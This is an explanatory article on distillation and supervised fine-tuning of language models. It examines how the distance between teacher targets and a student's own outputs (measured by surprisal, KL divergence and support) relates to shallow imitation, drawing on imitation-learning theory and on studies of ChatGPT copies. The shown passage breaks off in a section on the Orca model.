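# How far training targets can sit from a model's own outputs before imitation becomes shallow

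## What it means for a target to be far away and for imitation to be shallow

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers shape its behaviour by training it further on examples of the text they want. These examples often come from a human expert or a larger model. Researchers call the source of the examples the teacher and the model in training the student. Each output that the student learns to reproduce is a training target. Some students gain the skill behind the targets, while others pick up only the phrasing and confident tone and keep making the same mistakes.

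Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) described a well-known case of the second kind in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers that people had collected from ChatGPT, a much stronger system at the time. They then asked ChatGPT and one of the copies how actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method, improves on an older one, REINFORCE. ChatGPT gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. Its answer was mostly right, explaining that actor-critic adds a second network, the critic, whose estimates steady the updates. The copy's answer had the same structure, but it stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic, and the rest of the copy's answer was no more accurate.

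Imitation is shallow when the student model learns the form of its targets without the accuracy, knowledge or skill that produced them. One possible cause is that the targets were too far from anything the student could have written itself. Testing this requires a definition of "far", and researchers use several.

### Training on someone else's text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far (together, the prefix), it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats.

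Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a pretrained model and a set of prompts with target outputs, and adjusts the model so that the target tokens become more probable. For a prompt x and a target with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the loss is

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Each term is the surprisal of one token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token to which the student assigned a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. SFT changes the student most on the tokens to which it assigned the lowest probability, as Thinking Machines, an AI company, illustrates token by token in its technical post *On-Policy Distillation*. This happens whether those tokens express an insight or a formatting habit.

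Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher, and what the student can match depends on the developer's access to the teacher. Many commercial systems return only text, so the developer samples answers from the teacher and runs SFT on them. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) call this black-box distillation in *MiniLLM*. With an open teacher, the student can learn from the full probabilities at each position, such as 65% for one token and 30% for another, instead of from a single token. Sampled text leads towards the same optimum on average, but each sample shows only one token per position, so the student needs many samples to learn the alternatives.

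Text is on-policy if it is sampled from the current student and off-policy if it comes from any other source. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) classifies even the output of an earlier version of the student as off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move of the novice's own game.

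### Measuring the distance

Average surprisal is the easiest distance to compute, since it needs only the text and the student. Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the same number. A student's own text also has some surprisal, so Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, subtract that amount and call the remainder the perplexity premium. They trained small models to operate websites, using corrections that the much stronger GPT-5.5 wrote for the small models' failures. The premium came mostly from the reasoning before each action. The action tokens, which repaired the failure, accounted for only a few percent of the loss. An average over a whole answer can therefore mostly measure wording.

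KL divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q, over the same tokens. KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), and its value generally depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL puts the teacher first and grows when the student gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL puts the student first and grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

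Suppose only three tokens are possible at some point in an answer, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Teacher A gives them 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, and Teacher B gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. For A, the forward KL is 0.30 ln(0.30/0.70) + 0.65 ln(0.65/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05), or about 0.37 nats. The other entries below are calculated in the same way.

| Distance from the student | Teacher A | Teacher B |
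|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal of the teacher's tokens | 1.16 nats | 2.78 nats |
| Premium over the student's own tokens (0.75 nats) | 0.41 nats | 2.04 nats |
| Forward KL (teacher to student) | 0.37 nats | 2.39 nats |
| Reverse KL (student to teacher) | 0.35 nats | 2.11 nats |
| Student's probability on the teacher's top tokens (at least 90% of the teacher's mass) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tokens shared by the two models' top-two lists | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

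SFT minimises the forward KL. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) notes that forward KL on a dataset corresponds to maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning. Song and Zheng show that the expected loss equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, or unpredictability. On text from teacher A, the loss starts at 1.16 nats. A's entropy accounts for 0.79 of that, which training cannot remove, and the forward KL accounts for the other 0.37. Someone who has only the text can measure the total but not the two parts, so they can't tell whether high surprisal means that the teacher differs from the student or only that the teacher is varied.

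When a student is too small to match its teacher exactly, the direction of KL used in training affects which errors it makes. Gu and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. Minimizing forward KL spreads the curve across the peaks, which puts probability in the gaps between them, where the teacher has almost none. Minimizing reverse KL fits the curve to one major peak and ignores the rest. In language, the gaps correspond to text that the teacher would hardly ever write, and a weak student trained with forward KL can end up producing it.

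The last two rows of the table concern support, which formally means every token with a probability above zero. Language models give nearly every token some tiny probability, so in practice support means the tokens with more than a negligible share. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, measure it by the fraction of top-k tokens that the two models share. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, add up the student's probability on the smallest set of tokens that holds, say, 90% of the teacher's probability. The second measure separates A and B far more sharply here. Support also matters for the choice of method. The student writes B's most likely token only once in twenty tries, so a teacher that only scores the student's own text can seldom reward it. SFT on B's text presents that token nine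 times in ten. Thinking Machines describes SFT as adding support for new tokens, and reverse-KL methods as working within the existing support.

None of these numbers measures differences in meaning. Teacher A is close to the student by every row, yet its most likely token is different, and if that token is "not", a student that matched A would usually give the opposite answer. The token to which Teacher B gives 0.90 probability might just be a synonym of the student's most likely token.

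A target can be familiar token by token, given each prefix, and still run through situations that the student never reaches. The student then gets no training in the situations it does reach, where one error can lead to the next. Ishmam and Marino tested the effects of familiar situations and familiar wording separately. When GPT-5.5 took over at the point of failure and finished the task, the student trained on the result completed 17.5% of test tasks. When GPT-5.5 instead corrected each step on the web pages that the student had reached, the student completed 33.0%. Adding samples of the student's writing to the prompt, so that the corrections came out in its style, raised this to 41.1%. Each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so the evidence here is strong for the benefit of familiar situations and somewhat weaker for that of familiar wording.

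Gaps in knowledge or capability are a separate kind of distance. Thinking Machines gives the example of a company's internal documents, which no pretrained model has seen. A model of any size can only guess at their contents, even if the prose is ordinary. For reasoning, *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap directly by revealing the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and checking whether the student can finish it. Over the same 1,000 solutions, a model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time, and a model with 4 billion succeeded 91.9% of the time. A student that succeeds after 75% but fails after 25% can do the final computation but is missing an earlier step. A student that fails at all three points cannot use that solution as it stands, even though every line is correct.

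### Distance and quality

Quality is how well an output does its job, judged here relative to the student's own outputs. Quality and distance can vary separately, but developers usually want targets that are better than the student's outputs, and better targets are often further away. This makes it easy to attribute the effects of one to the other.

| | Near the student's own text | Far from it |
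|---|---|---|
| **Better than the student's outputs** | GPT-5.5's corrections in the web agent's own style (Ishmam and Marino) | Maths solutions from a strong model of another family, with twice the surprisal of a rival teacher's |
| **Worse than the student's outputs** | The predictions of the student's own earlier version (Li, Zuo and colleagues) | Faulty answers from an old, weak model in a format the student never uses (an invented case) |

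The lower left cell shows that a nearby target is not necessarily a good one. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a small maths model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it, on-policy, towards the version from before that training. Because the target was easy to absorb, the model fell back almost exactly to its old scores.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison for the upper right cell between teachers of similar accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned five students on solutions to the same 5,000 problems from each of 11 teachers. Two of the teachers, Qwen-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, score 82.5 and 83.4 on the maths tests. For the student Qwen-2.5-7B, the average surprisal was 0.65 nats on Qwen-3-8B's solutions and 1.36 on GPT-OSS-20B's. The student scored 52.0 after training on Qwen-3-8B's solutions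 and 42.7 after training on GPT-OSS-20B's. Teacher accuracy cannot explain this gap, but the two teachers differ in more than surprisal, since Qwen-3-8B comes from the student's own model family.

Text written by human experts may also be far from a student model's own outputs. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that summaries by Qwen3-14B were more familiar to all four small student models than the experts' summaries, and were better training targets. Distance depends on both the student and the text. The same Qwen3-14B summaries had a perplexity of 19.3 for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and 9.7 for one with 8 billion.

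The distance can be very small even when the output is gibberish. When a student starts repeating itself, a teacher given that repetitive prefix will also predict more repetition. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes near-zero disagreement on responses that are worthless as a whole, and Zhang and colleagues observed the same thing during training and named it spurious agreement. Thinking Machines had called reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low value always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability, but this can hold at every token of a worthless answer.

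### Signs of shallow imitation

The claim that imitation is shallow should be testable. The most direct test compares how people rate a model's answers with how accurate those answers are, and the pattern to look for is higher ratings with lower accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues report that crowd workers rated about 70% of outputs from models trained to imitate ChatGPT as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The proportion of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17 to 10, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. The size of the fall may be overstated, because the test counts only exact matches and a model that has learned to chat may bury a correct answer in a paragraph. The scoring method is less likely to explain why the score didn't rise.

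Gains from shallow imitation should also be limited to the topics in the training data. Training on broad conversation did not improve factual recall, but the same base model rose from 17 to 22 when trained on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. This gain alone doesn't show whether the student learned new facts or only the right format for facts it already had.

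Another check is to verify the content line by line, as with the actor-critic answer. For models that write out their reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), this means checking the reasoning as well as the final result. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For six students trained on R1's reasoning it was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 of comparable models without that training. The students matched R1's overall length but not the way R1 varied it from problem to problem. Yet their average accuracy was higher, 90.0% against 85.7%. Human reaction time is also a debatable yardstick, because different problems might be hard for a model that reasons soundly. Imitation can be shallow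 in one respect and useful in another, so a claim that it is shallow should specify in what respect.

Last, the behaviour should survive a change of situation. Ishmam and Marino trained on one version of a set of websites and tested on five other versions, and success dropped by less than five points. On the live web, every method succeeded less than 8% of the time, though theirs roughly doubled the success rate of the best rival for the larger of two students. Whether a student passes this test depends heavily on how much the tester changes the situation, so a result is hard to interpret without that detail.

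### Why no single number marks the limit

Developers could filter their data by one of these distances if it had a safe maximum, but the evidence for one is mixed. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports that training data with lower perplexity under the base model went with larger gains on many tasks, and that perplexity predicted those gains better than topic similarity did. Yang and colleagues found that less surprising data did not always produce larger gains. Solutions from a third teacher, Nemotron-Super, were slightly less surprising to Qwen-2.5-7B than Qwen-3-8B's (0.60 nats against 0.65), and the two teachers were equally accurate, but the student scored 48.3 after training on Nemotron-Super's solutions and 52.0 after training on Qwen-3-8B's. The student may learn little from solutions that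 are already very familiar. Yang and colleagues get better predictions by also counting how high each target token ranks among the student's options.

We can't tell from a teacher's score how far a target can be from the student's own outputs before imitation becomes shallow. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher scored 27.0 on a test of learning from supplied documents, but it produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. The best student scored 22.8 and learned from a teacher that scored 23.9. The amount of data and what the student already knows also affect the outcome, and few experiments hold all of these fixed at once.

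Any conclusions have to draw on several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. These include proofs about idealised learners and attempts to copy chatbots and large reasoning models. Controlled experiments add new facts or skills, swap one teacher for another, or rewrite the same content in more familiar words. Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy training vary whose text the student learns from, and some also measure changes in its other abilities. Weak-to-strong studies reverse the usual arrangement by training a strong model on targets worse than its own best work.

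## Theory of what a student can copy from a better teacher

Roboticists used imitation learning long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In imitation learning, a program is trained on recordings of an expert, such as someone driving a car or playing a game, to choose the expert's action in each situation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on those recordings. SFT is the same method with tokens as the actions. Work on imitation learning and language models suggests four reasons why a student may fall short of its teacher: small errors may compound, the student may be too small to match the teacher, it may lack the teacher's knowledge, or it may almost never generate anything like the targets.

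### Errors that build on one another

If a model trained to copy an expert driver drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no example of how to steer back, so it is likely to drift further. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps and, on the teacher's path, the student chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is then at most ε. In the worst case every later step is bad too, so the first mistake leads to at most T bad steps. Adding up T × ε over the T steps where the first mistake could come gives an expected total of at most T²ε bad steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,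 note that the bound is tight, since in some tasks the number of bad steps does grow this fast.

The student's total penalty is far lower when a single mistake does limited damage. Assume that if the student makes one wrong choice and the teacher then takes over, the mistake adds at most u to the total penalty. If the teacher takes over after token 500 instead of after token 499, the only change is that the student chooses token 500. The expected penalty therefore rises by at most u times the student's chance of choosing wrongly there. Moving the handover from the start to the end of a T-token answer takes T such changes, so the student's expected total penalty exceeds the teacher's by at most uTε. Here ε is the student's error rate on its own text, which may be higher than its error rate on the teacher's.

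With an error probability of 0.001 per token, the two extremes look like this:

| Length of answer | Chance of no slip | Expected bad tokens if every slip is repaired at once | Expected bad tokens if no slip is ever repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 99% | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 tokens | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 1 | 368 |

In the last column, token t is bad with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the entry is the sum of these probabilities over all tokens. Going from 10 to 100 tokens multiplies the entry by 89, close to the hundredfold increase in T². At 1,000 tokens, the bound T²ε equals the length of the answer, so it no longer rules anything out. Real text falls between the two columns. An awkward word rarely harms the next sentence, but a wrong sign in a line of algebra can spoil everything after it unless the student checks its work.

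Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains the student on the situations its own actions lead to. The student first clones the teacher's demonstrations. It then performs the task, and the teacher labels each situation the student encounters with the action the teacher would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the student on all the data collected so far, and repeats the process. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the students has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the average error of the best single student on all the collected situations.

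This guarantee is useful only if u is small and some student can reach a low ε. With language-model teachers, u may be large, since they tend to continue a student's repetition instead of ending it. Song and Zheng trace on-policy distillation back to DAgger, but they leave open how reliable the teacher is on the student's prefixes and how much the student can learn from it there.

These results made cloning look inherently worse than interactive training on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this does not follow if the student trains with the log loss, which is also the loss in SFT. Minimising it selects the student under which the teacher's complete sequences are most probable. This lets them bound the chance of any disagreement over a whole sequence, instead of the error at each step. Until they first disagree, student and teacher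 are in the same situation, so this chance is the same along the teacher's path as along the student's. For a deterministic teacher, the student's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, N the number of candidate students and R the largest possible total reward. If a grader marks each answer right or wrong, R is 1 and length does not appear at all. A million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5% give a shortfall of at most 1.4 percentage points for answers of any length. (A real network has vastly more than a million possible settings, so the number only illustrates the formula.) If every token earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

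The table above is consistent with this because it holds the error rate at 0.001 for every length. In Foster and colleagues' setting, longer demonstrations give the student more tokens to learn from, so the error per token falls as length grows. This requires that the student use the same parameters at every position, as transformer language models do, and that it can represent the teacher exactly. When the teacher samples its words at random, the guarantee is weaker. The shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it can take four times the data.

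Experiments by Foster and colleagues suggest that longer tasks can still be harder to imitate when the added length makes the teacher's behavior harder to learn. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clone noticeably worse. When a transformer learned to close brackets in the right order, errors rose with length, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex network. They also construct a two-step task where the teacher's first move is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. A clone needs very many demonstrations to learn the first move, while a student trained with DAgger learns the correction after a few attempts. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that a student can match a distant teacher's results without being able to copy its moves.

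### A student too small to match its teacher

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study misspecification, where no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher. One of their examples is distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. They measure how far a student is from the teacher by squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outputs in common. Under the SFT loss, the trained student's distance can exceed the best available student's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

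In an invented example, every answer is 1,000 tokens long, and one in 10,000 of the teacher's answers uses a notation that student A cannot write. A copies all the others exactly. On an answer with that notation, A's loss is 5 nats per token too high, or 5,000 nats in total, which averages to 0.5 nats per answer across the whole set. Student B can write the notation, but its loss is 0.0003 nats per token too high everywhere, or 0.3 nats per answer. SFT selects B because its average loss is lower, even though A's squared distance from the teacher is only about 0.0001 and B's is about 0.14. A few targets that are very far from the student can therefore distort what it learns from all the rest.

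Mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's inside the logarithm caps the loss on any one token. This helps, but it requires the teacher's probabilities and doesn't remove the growth with length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that comparing candidates on whole sequences could remove this growth, but the computation is impractical. They also prove that no method built from per-token losses can avoid the growth in every case, and the proof covers even some interactive methods. The proof uses cases where each position has its own parameters and the best student is almost perfect, so we can't use it to estimate how much a real model loses.

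As with the bell curve fitted to several peaks, the direction of the KL divergence determines what a student gives up when it cannot match its teacher. Suppose a teacher gives directions to a station by either of two routes, equally often: left at the church and left at the bank, or right at both. No other combination reaches the station. The student cannot take its first instruction into account when it chooses the second. Minimising forward KL, as SFT does, produces a student that chooses "left" half the time at each junction. It matches the teacher's rate for each word exactly, but half of its directions mix the two routes and are wrong. This is called mode covering, where a mode is a peak in the teacher's distribution.

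A student that always gave the left-hand route would be right every time, but its forward KL would be infinite because it gives the other route no probability. Reverse KL over the whole answer is lowest for students that always give one route. It is 0.69 nats for them and infinite for a student that ever mixes the two routes in one answer. This preference, called mode seeking, means the student loses the teacher's other answers, and the route it keeps may not be the better one. Scoring tokens separately can also lose the benefit of reverse KL. An even choice at the church matches the teacher perfectly, so a method that ignores what follows won't correct it, and half the directions will still be wrong. Song and Zheng note that the sequence-level objective of Gu and colleagues does account for each token's effect on later prefixes. If the student is large enough to match its teacher, both directions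 of KL have the same optimum.

### Answers the student has no way of knowing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up even when every target is true. In his example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of Star Wars. If it already has this fact from pretraining, it learns to state what it knows. But if it is trained to name the spin-off film about Han Solo and has never come across *Solo*, it learns to answer without any basis. Schulman predicted that smaller models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions and also hallucinate more.

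Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains how training on answers a student doesn't know can teach it to guess. The student might just memorise each answer, which does little harm or good. But developers want fine-tuning to generalise, and the general lesson of such examples is to produce a plausible answer whether or not one knows it. A student may also learn to decline questions it can answer, if the teacher, ChatGPT, declined them.

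The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, written when GPT-3 was current, supplies the mathematics. If the teacher's output x depends on information h that the student lacks, the best imitation is

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from this is equivalent to drawing h at random from the student's beliefs and then writing as if h were known. Suppose the student gives three possible birthplaces of some person probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and that these beliefs are accurate. A teacher who knows the answer names the right place without hedging. The ideal imitator names the three places at those rates, also without hedging because the teacher never hedged, and is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time. It would be right 40% of the time if it always named the most likely place. The student's probabilities still contain the uncertainty, and sampling several answers would reveal it,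 but a single answer doesn't show it.

The same essay extends the argument from facts to skills. Someone good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a student that copies this person will use one just as rarely, even though the student needs a calculator more. By the same reasoning, a solution that skips steps obvious to the teacher could train a weaker student to skip steps it needs.

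A guess can also mislead the student that made it. If a well-informed teacher writes that someone was born in Lyon, the sentence is good evidence that they were. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a sequence model can treat its own actions as evidence in the same way, and calls the resulting errors delusions. A student that guesses Lyon continues as if a source had confirmed it, so its missing knowledge leads to compounding errors. The paper proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about hidden facts. To learn this, the student needs a teacher that shows what it would have done in the student's place. The problem does not arise when no hidden information affects the teacher's choices.

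Goldberg's remedy is reinforcement learning, with a high reward for correct answers, a lower one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors. With rewards of 1, 0 and −2, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability p of being right satisfies p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3. Goldberg limits the argument to questions the student must answer from memory, and considers SFT very effective when the prompt supplies the facts, as in summarisation.

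Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might teach it the missing fact, much as pretraining does, so it would no longer be guessing. The second was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models after SFT hallucinated less than base models and less than models with further reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. The first objection seems more serious, and only experiments that train models on facts they don't know can settle it.

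### Targets the student almost never writes

Goldberg acknowledges that this remedy fails if the student never writes "I don't know", because there is then no such answer to reward. The developer therefore has to begin with some SFT on examples of that answer. The same problem affects every method that learns only from scores on the student's own text, since outputs the student never produces can't be scored.

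In the earlier three-token example, the student writes Teacher B's most likely token once in twenty tries. A solution that needs five such choices in a row would appear about once in 3.2 million attempts, so finding it by sampling from the student is impractical, whereas SFT trains the student on it directly.

A low score on a bad token does little to point the student towards a good one. According to Song and Zheng, when an update suppresses a sampled token, the logits of the other tokens (their scores before conversion into probabilities) rise in proportion to the student's current probabilities. Suppose the student samples its most probable token, to which Teacher B gives a low probability. If the student gives the second token a probability of 0.25 and the third 0.05, the second token's logit rises five times as much as the third's, even though the teacher gives the second token a probability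 of only 0.05 and the third 0.90.

*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems with distant teachers. Tokens to which the teacher assigns extremely low probability produce huge negative scores, which can destabilise training, and the student's attempts at hard problems may contain little worth reinforcing. In the paper's method, the teacher writes the opening of a solution and the student continues it, so the student trains from partial solutions it would seldom reach alone.

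The limit is practical, since a developer can always draw more samples. It is also looser when the teacher's probabilities for all tokens are available at each position. The student can then learn a token it has never sampled, if it reaches the right prefix.

### Where the predictions agree and conflict

All four arguments predict that style will transfer more easily than substance. A confident tone appears in nearly every target, takes little capacity to represent and requires no particular facts. Most pretrained models can already produce it, and small errors in style rarely spoil the rest of an answer. So if a student has copied the teacher's tone but not its accuracy, we can't tell from that alone which of the four causes is responsible.

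Varying the length of the answers and the amount of data helps to separate these causes of failure. Compounding errors and limited capacity should do more damage in long answers, whereas a missing fact can make even a one-word answer wrong. More demonstrations should reduce the error per token, but they cannot make a student represent a teacher that is beyond its capacity. Adding questions whose answers the student doesn't know could strengthen its habit of guessing, unless it learns those answers.

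The arguments lead to conflicting advice about whose text to train on. Compounding errors are a reason to use the student's own text, but when the targets are distant, the support argument is a reason to start with the teacher's. If those distant targets contain facts the student lacks, the knowledge argument is a reason not to use SFT on them. Switching to on-policy distillation may not solve this. A teacher that can answer the question gives "I don't know" a low probability, so its scores can discourage abstaining as well as wrong guesses. A correctness reward avoids this if it penalises abstaining less than a wrong answer.

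None of the arguments gives a maximum distance in nats. The damage from compounding errors depends on whether the student can recover from its mistakes, and the damage from missing knowledge depends on which facts the student has. Only the support argument ties the limit directly to the student's own probabilities, and that limit depends on the number of samples. A solution that the student writes once in 3.2 million attempts is very unlikely to appear in a thousand samples, but would probably appear about three times in ten million.

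## Copies of proprietary chatbots and of large reasoning models

The theory predicts that a student will pick up its teacher's style more easily than its accuracy. Copies of commercial systems were an early large-scale test of this. In 2023, developers mostly trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and the copies matched its style much better than its accuracy. From late 2024, developers instead trained students on reasoning models' long chains of thought, and these students improved greatly at mathematics and programming. The teachers were much stronger than the students in both periods, so the gap in ability can't by itself explain why the outcomes differed.

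### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Several groups had claimed that their open models nearly matched ChatGPT, and Vicuna's developers put theirs at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues trained their own copies to check such claims. They distinguished local imitation, which copies the teacher on one task, from broad imitation, which aims to copy everything the teacher does.

The broad dataset came from public ChatGPT outputs: about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. The local dataset contained 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions. The student models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 or 13 billion). Training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

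About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. Their high ratings (about 70% of answers equal or better) soon levelled off as the researchers added data. The researchers also ran three tests with known answers: Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Broad imitation didn't improve the students on any of them, and some scores fell. The results on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, show how much the choice of data mattered:

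| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Local imitation | 22 | 27 |

Local imitation closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. The larger model was also three to five points ahead in every row. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data on the other tests too.

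The results for style were different. The researchers compared each copy's answers with ChatGPT's, then compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set it wrote for the same prompts. The second comparison gives a rough ceiling on how closely a copy could match ChatGPT, since ChatGPT doesn't match itself perfectly.

| Measure of style | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
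|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The copies had fully learned ChatGPT's authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, while their use of lists was still increasing at 150 million. They also produced less toxic text because they had learned to decline questionable requests, as ChatGPT does. This style is useful, and Gudibande and colleagues recommend imitation as a cheap way to get it if the base model is already strong.

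They argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. A fine-tuning dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data can't make up for what a weaker base model never learned. They also cite Schulman's warning that training a student on targets beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess.

The gap between teacher and student explains the local results less well than the broad ones. ChatGPT wrote the targets for the same students in both cases, but the local dataset raised accuracy and the broad one lowered it, so the gap cannot be the only reason broad imitation failed. The broad data contained few examples like the test questions, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the mismatch between conversational training and short-answer tests.

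The study has other limits. The base models were weak by later standards, and the researchers used size as a stand-in for quality. They tried only SFT and simple data collection methods. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the test questions during its own training, which would make the gap look larger than it was.

### How style misleads raters and model judges

A crowd worker who has never studied reinforcement learning is unlikely to notice that the copy's answer about actor-critic is wrong, because the structure and tone are right and checking the content takes time. Gudibande and colleagues also removed programming prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. This was sensible, but it excluded answers whose errors are easy to expose by running the code.

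Replacing the workers with a model didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4's ratings of the copies showed the same trends as the human ones. In *Orca*, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) measured how far off such a judge can be. GPT-4 rated Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, but Vicuna reached only 64% of ChatGPT's score on professional and academic exams with known answers, and 48% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The last figure may be too low, since ChatGPT might have trained on some of those tasks. GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers, and models trained on GPT-4's text tended to write them. GPT-4's verdict also depended on the order of the two answers, and Vicuna's test set had only 80 prompts.

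Public rankings can correct for part of this bias. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site's operators give each model a strength score s that best accounts for the votes. With style control, they add a term for the difference in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w·d))

Here d is the difference between the two answers in features such as length, headings, lists and bold text, and w is the weight that voters appear to give it. Each feature has its own weight. Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A writes longer answers, so that w·d is 0.4. A will win about 60% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would put A ahead, but a style-controlled ranking adjusts for length and would rank the two equally.

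The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shared first place in the style-controlled ranking that month, so length and formatting alone don't explain its popularity. But style control corrects only for features that a program can count. If a false answer and a true one have the same length and layout, the correction has no effect, and the ranking depends on whether voters notice the error. Style control would probably have lowered the ratings of the ChatGPT copies without showing how inaccurate they were.

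### Training on explanations and chains of thought

Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft wrote *Orca* partly as a reply to Gudibande and colleagues, who had argued that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and far more diverse dataset. To build one, the Microsoft team took five million prompts from FLAN-v2, a large public collection of language tasks, and collected ChatGPT's answers to all of them and GPT-4's answers to one million. They added one of 16 system messages to each prompt. Most of these asked for detail or an explanation, for example by telling the teacher model to think step by step and justify its answer. The student model therefore trained on explanations as well as answers.

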